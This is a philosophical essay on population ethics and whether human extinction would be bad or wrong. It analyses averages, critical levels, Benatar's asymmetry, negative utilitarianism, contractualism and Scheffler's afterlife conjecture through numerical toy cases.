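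Suppose one of the 90 later people in CONTINUE has a welfare of −20 and the other 89 still have 60. Those 89 lives contain 5,340 units of welfare, but if none of that welfare counts, the one miserable life makes CHILDLESS the better outcome. A larger future would be worse still, because it would contain more miserable people.

Mogensen replies that this inference is mistaken. According to the *Paper summary* of his article, when one change makes an outcome worse and another does not make it better, the two together need not make it worse. He says the same about Benatar's related argument about the good and bad things within a single life.

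Greedy neutrality makes it easier to see how this could be true. If the 90 later people all have 50, and 50 is in the neutral range, their future is not worse than CHILDLESS. Suppose 89 of them rise to 60 and one falls to −20. The gains total 890 and the loss is 70. If this change is an improvement, the mixed future isn't worse than CHILDLESS either. The happy lives can then stop the miserable one from making the future worse than extinction, even though they don't make it better than extinction. Someone who thinks that no gains to comfortable people could justify one person's misery will deny that the change is an improvement, and for her Holtug's argument still stands. But she is relying on a view about the special importance of suffering that isn't part of the asymmetry itself.

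The same problem arises for duties. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers the rule that we should choose whatever does the least total harm. On this rule, we harm people if they could have been better off, and we also harm anyone we create with a bad life. Suppose we can create either nobody or three people, Eve and Cain with welfare 10 each and Abel with welfare −1. Only Abel would be harmed, so the rule requires us to create nobody.

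Thomas rejects this with a case about risk. We toss a coin before creating Eve, who will have a welfare of 100 if it lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. It is hard to believe that such a tiny chance of a bad life makes it wrong to create her, particularly since every child runs some risk of one. We should presumably judge an uncertain life by its expected welfare, the average of its possible levels weighted by their probabilities.

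Suppose we create three people, and a fair draw will give one of them a welfare of −1 and the other two 10. Each has an expected welfare of (10 + 10 − 1) ÷ 3, or a little over 6. If a gamble this good is acceptable for each of them, it seems acceptable to create all three. Yet we know that exactly one of them will have a bad life, just as Abel does. Thomas takes this as a reason to apply the asymmetry to groups. If the additional people would have bad lives on average, we ought not to create them, and if they would have good lives on average, we may create them but don't have to.

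Nobody deciding whether humanity should continue knows which future people will be miserable, so the draw is closer to our situation than a case in which we know Abel will be miserable. Someone could still insist that creating him in that case is wrong. On Thomas's view, a future that is good on average is permissible even if it contains very many bad lives, and Holtug's conclusion doesn't follow for duties either.

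Thomas explains this with the philosopher Joshua Gert's idea that a reason can justify an act without requiring it. The happiness of Eve and Cain doesn't require us to create anyone, but it can justify creating a group that includes Abel. If good lives can justify creating a miserable person, can they also justify making existing people worse off? Suppose that creating two people at 9 would lower Adam from 10 to 9. Thomas calls versions of the asymmetry that permit this *soft* and versions that forbid it *hard*. On a hard version, we could not keep humanity going if doing so made us even slightly worse off.

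Roberts's judgement that we should feed a starving child instead of creating a happy one supports the hard version. But it is difficult to explain why good lives could make up for Abel's misery but not for Adam's loss of a single unit. The published version of the paper (Thomas 2022) adds arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm but can never require it. This is greedy neutrality's counterpart for duties.

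Thomas also applies several versions of the asymmetry to a choice about the long-run future. In the example, humanity will probably have a great future, but there are small and equal chances of extinction and of a *drab* future, in which lives are barely worth living on average and many are bad. For the same sacrifice by people alive now, we can replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of a drab future with an equal chance of a great one. The two options increase expected total welfare by the same amount.

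Both hard versions require us to improve the drab future, while both soft versions allow either improvement. None of the four requires us to prevent extinction, but none allows us to do nothing if, as Thomas assumes, the expected misery in the drab future outweighs the burden on present people. That assumption could hold for a future with trillions of people even if only a tiny share of them had bad lives. In a talk on the paper, Thomas concludes that many versions of the asymmetry support work to make bad future lives fewer and less bad.

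Many people would still say that it is simply better for humanity to survive, and would count this against the asymmetry. Knutsson (2015) reports Meacham's reply that such examples bring in irrelevant issues. Someone who regrets CHILDLESS may be thinking of the end of music and science, or of what Frick calls the final value of humanity. Neither concern implies that adding one more happy person to a flourishing world would improve it. The reply is fair, but it does not rule out that part of the regret is about the good lives themselves.

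A person who believes that can accept the asymmetry as a claim about duty but reject it as a claim about value. Broome suggests that the claim about duty may be the defensible part of the intuition, and Thomas regards total welfare as a leading candidate for what makes outcomes better, though we may not be required to increase it. On this view, the ten people in CHILDLESS do nothing wrong, but the world is 5,400 units worse than if they had had descendants.

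## Averages, thresholds and the priority of suffering

The figure of 5,400 comes from adding up everyone's welfare, which is only one way to give weight to future lives. Some theories count every life that will ever exist and can still rank CHILDLESS above CONTINUE, either because the later lives are not good enough or because they contain too much suffering.

### Averages and thresholds

The *average view* ranks outcomes by welfare per person. CONTINUE contains 6,200 units of welfare for 100 people, an average of 62, while CHILDLESS contains 800 units for ten people, an average of 80. A *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed threshold, *c*, from each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results. If *c* is zero, this is the total view. The table gives each outcome's average and its critical-level value for two thresholds.

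| Outcome | Average | Value with *c* = 50 | Value with *c* = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | 62 | 1,200 | −300 |
| CHILDLESS | 80 | 300 | 150 |
| KILLING | 40 | −100 | −250 |
| REPLACEMENT | 58 | 800 | −700 |

CHILDLESS has the highest average because the 90 later people live well but less well than the ten. If the 90 each had a welfare of 81, CONTINUE would come first. On the average view, adding future people can therefore be an improvement, but only if they raise the average. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion, since replacing excellent lives with a vast number of drab ones lowers the average.

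The average view also limits how much our survival can matter. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a welfare of 1. We can either raise all of them to 2 or create new people at 1.5. The average stays below 1.5 however many people we create, so on this view helping the existing people is always better.

Parfit objected to the average view with a case he called Hell Three. Sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and they truthfully say that any new children will suffer slightly less. Having these children would raise the average, so the view implies that having them would make things better. Most population ethicists find this extremely implausible. But Mogensen reports a survey in which he and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations, and people tended to approve of adding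 miserable lives if this raised the average. When the question was abstract, their mean answer was 3.31 on a scale where 1 meant "very bad" and 4 meant neither good nor bad. Perhaps people who compare two whole populations focus on averages because they ask which population they would rather belong to.

Broome's theory is a critical-level view in which *c* is his single neutral level. With *c* at 50, each later person in CONTINUE adds 10, and CONTINUE ranks first. With *c* at 65, each of them subtracts 5, even though a life at 60 is well worth living. Together they subtract 450, more than the 400 that the ten lose by dying early, so even KILLING ranks above CONTINUE. CHILDLESS overtakes CONTINUE when *c* passes 60, and KILLING does so when *c* passes about 64.4. Someone who accepts this ranking of outcomes can still hold that nobody may kill the ten.

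Defenders of a positive threshold want to avoid the repugnant conclusion, and some also want to give weight to long lives. If the threshold *c* is 3, one life worth 10 contributes 7, while two lives half as long and worth 5 each contribute a total of 4. Mogensen points out that these aims can conflict. A threshold high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion is probably above the welfare of most wild animals, even if their lives are worth living. Their existence would then make the world worse, and our destruction of wildlife would hardly count against us.

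The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson propose a lower threshold for species whose members have less integrated lives, and a threshold of zero for those that live only in the present. But this brings back the repugnant conclusion, because enough ants with barely good lives would be better than any population of flourishing humans, however large.

Thinking beings can fall below the threshold too. Robin Hanson has described a future economy of emulated minds, made by scanning human brains. He expects short-lived copies, existing for minutes or hours, to do most of the work. If each copy is a separate individual, none can accumulate much lifetime welfare. In that case, a future that might be very good on the total view would be a catastrophe on a critical-level view with a high threshold.

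### The sadistic conclusion

Both theories imply the *sadistic conclusion*, which Greaves defines as the claim that it is sometimes better to add a small number of people whose lives are not worth living than to add a larger number whose lives are worth living.

Suppose we must add to CHILDLESS either one person at −20 or the 90 later people at 60. The miserable person lowers the average to about 71, and the 90 happy people lower it to 62, so the average view favours adding the miserable person. A threshold of 65 gives the same verdict, because the miserable person subtracts 85 and the happy people subtract 450. A threshold of 50 avoids this verdict but not similar ones, since 100 people at 49 subtract 100 and one person at −20 subtracts only 70.

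The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out a stronger version. If the threshold is positive, then for any population in which everyone is miserable, there is a worse one in which everyone has a life worth living. If *c* is 50, a million people at −100 have a value of −150 million, while 3.1 million people at 1 have a value of about −152 million.

A critical-level theorist can reply that the name is misleading, because she doesn't recommend creating anyone miserable. She thinks both additions make things worse, and many small losses can together be worse than one large loss. Defenders of the average view can't give this reply, because on their theory adding miserable people can be an improvement, as Hell Three shows.

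She can also reply that the alternatives are no better. Tarsney and Thomas note that if a theory gives each life a single number and adds up the numbers, it implies the repugnant conclusion when the threshold is zero or negative, and Arrhenius's strong version of the sadistic conclusion when it is positive. To escape both, one has to give up an assumption behind the arithmetic. The two-number version of the total view drops the assumption that enough small goods can always outweigh a large one. Another option is to replace the single threshold with a range and call one outcome better than another only if it is better for every threshold in the range.

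The range makes the sadistic conclusion easier to avoid, but it creates another problem. If the range runs from 0 to 65, CONTINUE is better than CHILDLESS for thresholds below 60 and worse for those above, so neither outcome is better overall. CONTINUE is not better than KILLING either, because it is worse when the threshold is 65. This closely resembles the greediness that Broome objected to in the neutral range.

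### Counting everyone who has ever lived

The averages in the table leave out the dead. Greaves argues that the relevant average has to include everybody who ever lives, in which case the value of having a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. She finds it implausible that what we should do now could depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

Tarsney and Thomas show that counting the past also changes what the average view implies about extinction. They use *background population* for those who will exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose, including past people, animals and any distant aliens. If the background has an average welfare of *c*, then adding a group changes the overall average by

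(total welfare of the group − *c* × size of the group) ÷ (size of the group + size of the background)

The first part of this formula is the group's critical-level value, with the background's average as the threshold. If the background is enormous, the second part is almost the same whichever group we add. The first part then determines the ranking, so the average view ranks the groups as a critical-level view does. *Variable-value views*, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows, converge on the same ranking.

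Suppose 10,000 beings lived before the ten, with an average welfare of 0. The overall average is then about 0.61 in CONTINUE and 0.08 in CHILDLESS, and all four outcomes rank as they do on the total view. Four such earlier beings would be enough to put CONTINUE ahead of CHILDLESS. But if the 10,000 had an average welfare of 70, CHILDLESS would rank first with an average of 70.01, and KILLING, at 69.97, would rank above CONTINUE, at 69.92.

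The real background population is very large. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that one in ten died each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with about 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years raises the figure to 5 × 10²⁰. If we weight mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, the past mammals are still equivalent to about 10¹³ humans.

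To see how this affects the value of avoiding catastrophe, they imagine ten billion present people with an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with an average of 2 who will exist only if we avoid catastrophe. The background has an average of 0, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. They calculate how much present welfare we should give up for a small reduction in the risk. The table restates their results as the reduction in risk needed to justify a 2% loss of welfare for everyone alive now.

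| View | Background population | Reduction in risk that justifies a 2% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 1 in 100 |
| Average | 10¹³ | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | about 1 in a billion |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 0 | any | 1 in a billion |

Without a background population, the average is very close to 2 if humanity survives, whether there will be 10¹⁵ future people or 10¹⁷, so the number of future people hardly matters. With a large enough background population, it matters almost as much as on the total view.

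These figures assume that future people will fare better than the background. If small animals with short and slightly bad lives make up most of the background, the threshold is just below zero. Mogensen notes that the average view could then favour human survival even if future lives were, on average, slightly worse than nothing. If advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background, nobody knows whether the threshold is high or low. On the average view, human survival could then be enormously good or enormously bad, but it would no longer be a minor matter.

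A defender of the average view might count only beings whom we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that people who follow this rule at different times can work against each other. Suppose Ann must create either one person at 0 who lives now or one person at −1 who lives later. Ben will then add either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that person will have died by the time Ben chooses, so he ignores them and adds the person at 6, for an overall average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben counts that person and adds the three at 5, because this makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. Ann can foresee this, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

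Counting the background also has odd implications. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) imagine that our galaxy follows the average view and Andromeda the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof, which would bring our threshold close to zero and lead us to act much as they want. Tarsney and Thomas also show that counting the background removes much of the average view's original appeal. It can be better to add a huge number of drab lives than any given number of excellent ones if the background is large and has an average welfare of 0, and worse to add happy people than miserable ones if that average is above 0.

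### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar's argument for extinction would apply even if all future people flourished. In outline it runs:

1. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good.
2. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it.
3. If she never exists, the absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it.
4. So her pain makes existing worse than never existing in one respect, and her pleasure doesn't make it better in any.
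5. So existing is worse for her overall, however little pain her life contains.

Every real life contains some pain, so Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people or other conscious beings. He supports the second and third premises partly by arguing that they explain the procreation asymmetry. But if an absent pleasure can't be bad when there is nobody to miss it, it is hard to see why an absent pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy its absence.

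Mogensen sets the premises aside and rejects the last step, using Holtug's point that something bad together with something neutral need not be bad. He considers two possible lives for a man called Csaba. In the first, Csaba has a mild pleasure worth 1 in each of two periods and never suffers. Benatar says we should be indifferent between this painless life and never existing. In the second, Csaba has a pleasure worth 5 in the first period and a pain worth −1 in the second. The second life seems better for him than the first. If it is, it can't be worse than never existing. To resist this, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth suffering at one time for greater happiness at another. A wonderful holiday would then not be worth a sore arm from the vaccination beforehand.

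### Giving suffering priority

Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this leads to *negative utilitarianism*, the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering. On weaker views, happiness also counts, but suffering has extra weight.

To test these views on the four outcomes, we must divide each person's welfare into happiness and suffering. Suppose that a full life for one of the ten contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, and that dying early halves both. The later lives each contain 80 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Welfare is then the same as before, assuming the killings are painless. The last two columns of the table multiply suffering by 3 or by 10 before subtracting it from happiness.

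| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Suffering × 3 | Suffering × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTINUE | 8,200 | 2,000 | 2,200 | −11,800 |
| CHILDLESS | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | −1,000 |
| KILLING | 500 | 100 | 200 | −500 |
| REPLACEMENT | 7,700 | 1,900 | 2,000 | −11,300 |

CONTINUE comes first if suffering counts less than 4 times as much as happiness. CHILDLESS comes first if the weight is between 4 and 5, and KILLING comes first if it is above 5 or if only suffering counts. Whether giving suffering priority favours extinction therefore depends on how much priority it gets and how much suffering the future contains.

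On a subtler view, happiness can outweigh headaches and disappointments, but no amount of happiness for others can make up for a life of sufficiently terrible agony. A future with billions of people would almost certainly contain such a life, so this view could favour extinction even if almost everyone flourished. Its weak point is that enough happiness could make up for a life just short of that level of agony, but no amount could make up for a slightly worse one.

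Prioritarianism is the milder view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Adding a life at −20 therefore makes an outcome worse by more than adding a life at 20 makes it better, but enough good lives can still outweigh any bad one.

Concern for equality can also count against future people. CONTINUE contains 900 pairs of people whose welfare differs by 20 units, while everyone in CHILDLESS is equally well off. If each unequal pair makes things worse, CHILDLESS is better in this respect. Arrhenius suggests that equal pairs should count as good, and CONTINUE has 4,050 of these while CHILDLESS has 45. Even people who count only the unequal pairs usually think other values can outweigh inequality.

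### Painless destruction

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart asked what a negative utilitarian should think of a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer a little if they went on living, so for a negative utilitarian, using the weapon seems best. Mogensen notes that human extinction might not reduce suffering overall if animals survive. The argument works better if the weapon kills every being that can suffer.

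Smart's case combines an objection about value with one about conduct. Suppose the weapon would end a paradise whose inhabitants suffer only an occasional headache. It is hard to believe that an empty world would be better, or that anyone may kill all those people.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing. He holds that people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, and that even a painless death can harm them. He therefore favours extinction by people ceasing to have children rather than by killing. This fits his asymmetry, since death deprives someone who exists.

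This explains why Benatar can condemn the ten killings in KILLING, but it doesn't settle how he should rank the outcomes. On his view, each of the 90 later people in CONTINUE would be harmed by coming into existence. If those harms together are greater than what the ten lose, KILLING is the better outcome, although nobody may bring it about. That position is coherent, but many people would reject the ranking.

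In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends negative utilitarianism by comparing it with traditional utilitarianism. He takes both theories to hold that an act is right if no alternative has better results. A traditional utilitarian must then say that it would be right to kill everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, if new beings with slightly more total welfare would take their place. REPLACEMENT has this structure if each new mind has a welfare of 65. Knutsson thinks this is harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because we sometimes approve of killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, but killing people to make room for happier ones has no such defence.

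A traditional utilitarian may answer that such a replacement will never be the best option in practice. Knutsson replies that a negative utilitarian can give the same kind of answer, because human extinction could leave more wild animals to suffer, and a new civilisation might evolve and spread suffering through space. Both kinds of utilitarian can also say that we should cooperate with people who have different values. He sees no clear reason to think killing everyone is more likely to become the best option on one theory than the other.

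The comparison is effective against critics who are traditional utilitarians. It doesn't reassure someone who thinks that both theories permit far too much killing, and it doesn't answer the claim about value. Knutsson answers that claim separately by denying that anything is positively good for anyone. He says that his own greatest successes have brought mainly relief, and that when he calls an afternoon at a spa pleasant, he means that it contains less discomfort than usual. If he is right, the end of a paradise is no loss of happiness. But many people would describe their best experiences differently, and Knutsson accepts that the disagreement then depends on basic judgements.

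Other defenders revise the theory. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) bases it on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen says few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes a similar claim, citing Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who place themselves in "the negative utilitarian family". Yet Knutsson lists them both among the philosophers who have endorsed the argument from painless destruction.

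Someone can also believe that extinction would be less bad than survival without accepting any form of utilitarianism. Knutsson (2022) asks what such a person may do, considering only ordinary acts, such as arguing that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence. He sees no general reason why these acts should be wrong for her if they are permissible for everyone else. Her belief then affects how she weighs priorities but gives her no special permission to harm anyone.

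In the later paper *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) relies on the ethics of risk instead of a ranking of outcomes. He compares two drivers who speed past pedestrians. One is taking an injured stranger to hospital to save her from chronic pain, and the other wants only to make someone's pleasure more intense. Even if the danger to the pedestrians is the same, only the first driver seems justified. Knutsson concludes that it is especially wrong to expose people, without their consent, to a risk of extreme suffering for a benefit to others that relieves nothing bad. He thinks that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

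The analogy fits some of these efforts better than others. Preventing a pandemic also saves living people from early death, so its benefits are not purely extra happiness. Future people also differ from the pedestrians because each person who risks a terrible life also has a chance of a good one. They can't consent to that gamble, though this is true of every child.

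## Justifying extinction to each person, and the harm to a last generation

Scanlon's theory of right and wrong, *contractualism*, starts from the thought that someone who can't consent to a risk can still ask us to justify it. On his view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test an act, we imagine a principle that would permit it, then compare each affected person's objections to that principle with the objections others could raise to forbidding the act.

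Beard and Kaczmarek explain that, for Scanlon, an objection must concern what a principle means for somebody, so it isn't enough that the world would contain less of value. People must also object individually. Contractualists therefore see the early deaths in KILLING as giving each of ten people a strong objection to losing 40 units, rather than as a single loss of 400.

### Which objections to extinction count

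Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would cause existing people psychological trauma.

She accepts only the last two. People who suffer, die early or despair can object on their own behalf. The loss of civilisation is impersonal, so it doesn't count by itself. A composer could object that nobody will ever hear her life's work, but her objection would be to what extinction does to her.

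The missing future people raise a different problem, because their lives would have been good for *them*. In outline, her argument is:

1. We wrong a person only if we fail to take her interests into account.
2. To take someone's interests into account is to consider the burdens that a principle would impose on her.
3. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, she never exists and bears no burden.
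4. So we don't wrong her by not creating her.

By this test, nobody in CHILDLESS does anything wrong, since the ten lose nothing and the 90 never exist, so they cannot object. KILLING is clearly wrong, since no one's reasons for wanting to be free to murder could compare with the victims' reasons for wanting to live. But it is wrong in the same way as ten murders in a world that goes on afterwards. The end of humanity adds to the wrong only through whatever distress it causes to people who know about it.

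But contractualism may not cover everything that is wrong. Katz finds a tension in Scanlon's theory between explaining which acts are wrong and explaining what it is to wrong another person. If it explains only the second, the ten in CHILDLESS could wrong nobody and still act wrongly for some other reason. Frick, who is also a contractualist, denies that the missing lives make extinction wrong, but he can still appeal to humanity's final value.

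### Could the unborn object?

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with the reasons that Finneron-Burns accepts, but deny that contractualism forces her to reject the first reason. They rely on Parfit's late view that a good life benefits the person who lives it. We can fail to serve someone's interests by withholding a benefit as well as by imposing a burden. The objection to CHILDLESS then comes from the 90 people as they would be in CONTINUE, alive and glad of it, so we don't have to attribute complaints to people who never exist.

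Parfit thought differently in 2011, when he wrote that we can't appeal to the personal reasons of people who never exist and should appeal instead to the impartial reasons of people who do. In his last paper he gave more weight to reasons of benevolence. He also promised to return to the claim that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody, but he didn't do so in the paper, which was published after his death.

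Finneron-Burns also argues that existence can't be an interest, because a person must exist before she can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek answer with a case like Parfit's Sam, whose life would be terrible. We would presumably wrong such a person by creating him, so a burden can count even if it comes with existence.

This reply doesn't quite apply to the 90, for the same reason that Sam's case didn't settle the dispute with Roberts. Sam exists in the outcome we choose and so can object to it, but the 90 never exist in it. Finneron-Burns treats this difference as decisive, which Beard and Kaczmarek think begs the question. But Beard and Kaczmarek's own argument assumes the opposite, that a person's interests can count against an outcome in which she never exists. They concede that nothing they say could force a contractualist to recognise such claims. They do show that the basic idea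 of justifying our acts to each person leaves the matter open. Excluding the unborn requires the further premise that only burdens give people grounds to object.

Finneron-Burns has the more practical worry that almost every principle would be rejected if everyone we leave unborn could object, because even trivial acts eventually affect who is conceived. The worry is most serious for philosophers who treat never existing as a welfare of zero. On their view, each of the 90 loses 60 in CHILDLESS, which is more than any murder victim loses in KILLING. Beard and Kaczmarek avoid this by treating existence as a different kind of benefit, which lets them give some priority to the claims of people who exist anyway.

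The amount of priority matters a great deal. If it is absolute, even the ten's smallest reason for remaining childless outweighs the claims of the 90. If it is slight, a couple who would simply rather not have children may wrong the child they never conceive. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge that many people think those who don't want children should never be required to have them. Each of the ten could object on this ground to a principle requiring them to reproduce, even if having children would leave their lifetime welfare at 80.

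So CHILDLESS is probably permissible even if the unborn have claims. Their number doesn't matter, whether it is 90 as in this case or the trillions there might be in reality, because contractualists don't add claims together. Beard and Kaczmarek make the missing people's interests count, but within Scanlon's theory those interests don't have the overwhelming weight they have on the total view.

### The doomsday and infertility cases

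Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives reasons to treat psychological trauma as much more than a minor addition to the deaths. By "the afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most of us would feel profound dismay, even though we wouldn't be around to see it.

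Some of that dismay would be for the people we love, who would die early. Scheffler removes this element by turning to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Everyone can still live a normal lifespan, so the infertility case resembles CHILDLESS except that nobody chose it. James describes a world of apathy and despair, and Scheffler finds the core of her picture believable. He predicts that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them. He calls this prediction the *afterlife conjecture*.

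Cancer research is an obvious example, because a cure may be a long way off and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long time. Novelists and composers usually have an audience in mind, and people who maintain a tradition want to hand it on. James's characters lose interest even in sex, food and music. Scheffler is less sure about these pleasures, but suggests that we may understand a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, so that even a fine meal might mean less to people who knew the chain was ending. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever, and friendship to keep much of its importance.

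Scheffler contrasts this with our calm about the fact that everyone alive today will die before very long, which world leaders don't treat as a crisis. The infertility case differs only in that no one new is born. He concludes that, in one important respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love.

Mark Johnston, who reviewed the lectures in the Boston Review, offers another explanation. We have always known that individuals die, and we love them as mortals, but we don't think of our species as having a familiar lifespan, so its approaching end shocks us in a different way. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison between strangers and loved ones. But whatever the explanation, the last generation could be badly demoralised.

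It is hard to know how badly a last generation would fare. Scheffler doesn't think people in the infertility case despair mainly because they will have nobody to look after them in old age, since reliable robot carers would not restore their spirits. He also doubts that people who grew up knowing they were the last, and so had no expectations to be disappointed, would cope as well as we cope with mortality. He thinks they might lack confidence in their activities from the start. He admits that all such predictions are speculative. This last one is especially uncertain for CHILDLESS, because the ten choose to be the last and may already care mostly about things that need no successors.

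Johnston lists many such things, including conversation, music, games, making love and helping someone in distress. He thinks the joy they bring is legitimate whatever happens later. A last generation might even feel thankful for everything good that human lives have contained, much as some dying people do.

### Losses that nobody notices

Distress is not the only possible harm. Scheffler distinguishes three ways in which what we value might depend on others living after us:

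- **Attitudes.** Things matter to us only if we *believe* that others will live on.
- **Value.** Things are valuable only if others *do* live on.
- **Justification.** We have good reason to care about things only if others do live on.

None of these applies to everything we value, and the afterlife conjecture directly supports only the first. To connect it to the others, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being who offers to help the people in the infertile world, either by restoring humanity's future or by giving everyone a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Most of us would think the drug a poor substitute, which suggests that we want our work to have a future, not just to feel as if it does. We could be wrong about this, though Scheffler thinks that is implausible for cancer research. He is less certain about purely intellectual work.

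The distinction matters for KILLING because the ten would feel no despair about the end of humanity if they died in their sleep without warning. But if the success of their projects depended on people who would now never live, each of them would still lose something besides years of life. This harm passes Scanlon's test because it happens to particular people, though it isn't quite the psychological trauma that Finneron-Burns describes. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, commenting on Scheffler's lectures, said that he had revealed a self-regarding reason to want humanity to survive, not a limit to our egoism. That helps the contractualist, because self-regarding reasons are the kind each person may bring to the test.

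Scheffler's argument also casts doubt on the figure of 80 for the ten in CHILDLESS. Suppose that living as the last generation would lower each of them to 65. Extinction would then be worse for all ten, but even someone who holds the equivalence view could accept this, because the loss is part of the process of dying out. If all ten knowingly chose it, none would have much reason to complain. If one longed for humanity to continue, she could object to losing 15, but the others could object more strongly to a principle that made them have children for her sake.

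Other minds might reduce the loss. In a note, Scheffler asks whether we would feel better if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared as humans died out. He thinks they might offer some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but doubts that we would find this as good as human survival.

### How far ahead this concern reaches

Frick objects that this kind of concern fades for distant generations. A cancer researcher needs patients to exist in the next century, but her work would be just as worthwhile if humanity died out in a million years instead of two million. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if it were due shortly after his own death.

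Scheffler accepts that the distant end of humanity doesn't trouble most of us. We seem to need only that there will be people for a long and indefinite time after our deaths. He isn't sure we have a reason for needing only this, and suspects that we can't take billions of years into account in our ordinary thinking about what matters. If Frick is right, Scheffler has explained why we should want the next several generations to exist, but not why it matters whether humanity lasts for millions of years.

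If anyone's life is to be worthwhile, its worth can depend only partly on later lives, or the dependence must run out after some number of generations. Johnston shows what would follow otherwise. If we needed our successors to live worthwhile lives, and they needed the same of theirs, we would seem to need every later generation too. But the last people will have no successors, so their lives would not be worthwhile, nor would their parents' lives, and so on back to ours. Human life would be like a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money and must eventually collapse. Since humanity is certain to end, nobody's life would ever have been worthwhile.

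### When should the last generation stop?

Handfield, in *A good exit*, makes both assumptions. He thinks that our strongest reasons to delay extinction are *partial*, meaning that they come from people's own attachments and projects, and that they belong mainly to the last few generations. In his model, *private goods* are those a generation produces and enjoys for itself, and *shared goods* are those it gains when later generations carry on its projects:

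welfare of a generation = private goods + shared goods

The table uses invented figures for an average member of each generation. A generation gains 10 in shared goods from each of the next three generations, if they exist. The sixth generation would live in terrible conditions.

| Generation | Private goods | Welfare if the fifth is the last | Welfare if the sixth is the last |
|---|---|---|---|
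| 1 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | −50 | – | −50 |

If the fifth generation has children, its welfare per head rises from 50 to 60 because someone will carry on its work. The third and fourth generations also gain 10 each, assuming that what happens after people die can affect how well their lives went. But the sixth generation's lives are so bad that, if all generations are the same size, the sum of welfare per head across generations falls from 340 to 320. The fifth generation therefore has a reason of its own to have children, even though an impartial judge would want it not to.

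Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it survives long enough. He assumes only that sufficiently good lives make the world better and sufficiently bad ones make it worse. Ten or twenty grim generations would not be enough to favour extinction, since better times might follow. But the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot to live on for millions of years before that. Even if our descendants move to other stars, the universe will eventually run short of usable energy. At some point people will foresee only wretched lives ahead, and impartial reasons will then favour ending the species sooner.

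Handfield doubts that impersonal values could change the verdict to favour keeping humanity going. Suppose everyone is about to die, and the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery could survive us for a while if somebody took one painful kick in the shins. Handfield thinks saving the paintings would not be worth the kick if nobody will ever see them. He allows that Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things may give us some reason to keep humanity going, but expects the growing misery of future lives to outweigh it.

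His argument about the distant future is persuasive, but it doesn't show that partial reasons are the strongest now. If each of the ten lost half their welfare by being childless, they would lose 400 units in total, while the 90 later people would have had 5,400. As long as the future looks good, impartial reasons are far stronger for anyone who gives good future lives much weight. Partial reasons are the main ones only for people who give those lives little or no weight, or once the prospects are bleak.

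Contractualism gives a clearer answer at that stage than it does about CHILDLESS. If the sixth generation were created, each of its members could object to a life at −50. Members of the fifth generation could object only that having no successors would make each of them worse off by 10. If Scanlon's test lets people object to having been created for a miserable life, it forbids the fifth generation to have children. Handfield leaves open whether creating such people harms them, but says that if it does, extinction may be compulsory. He also predicts that the people who face this choice will be slow to recognise this, because they will feel their own loss acutely.

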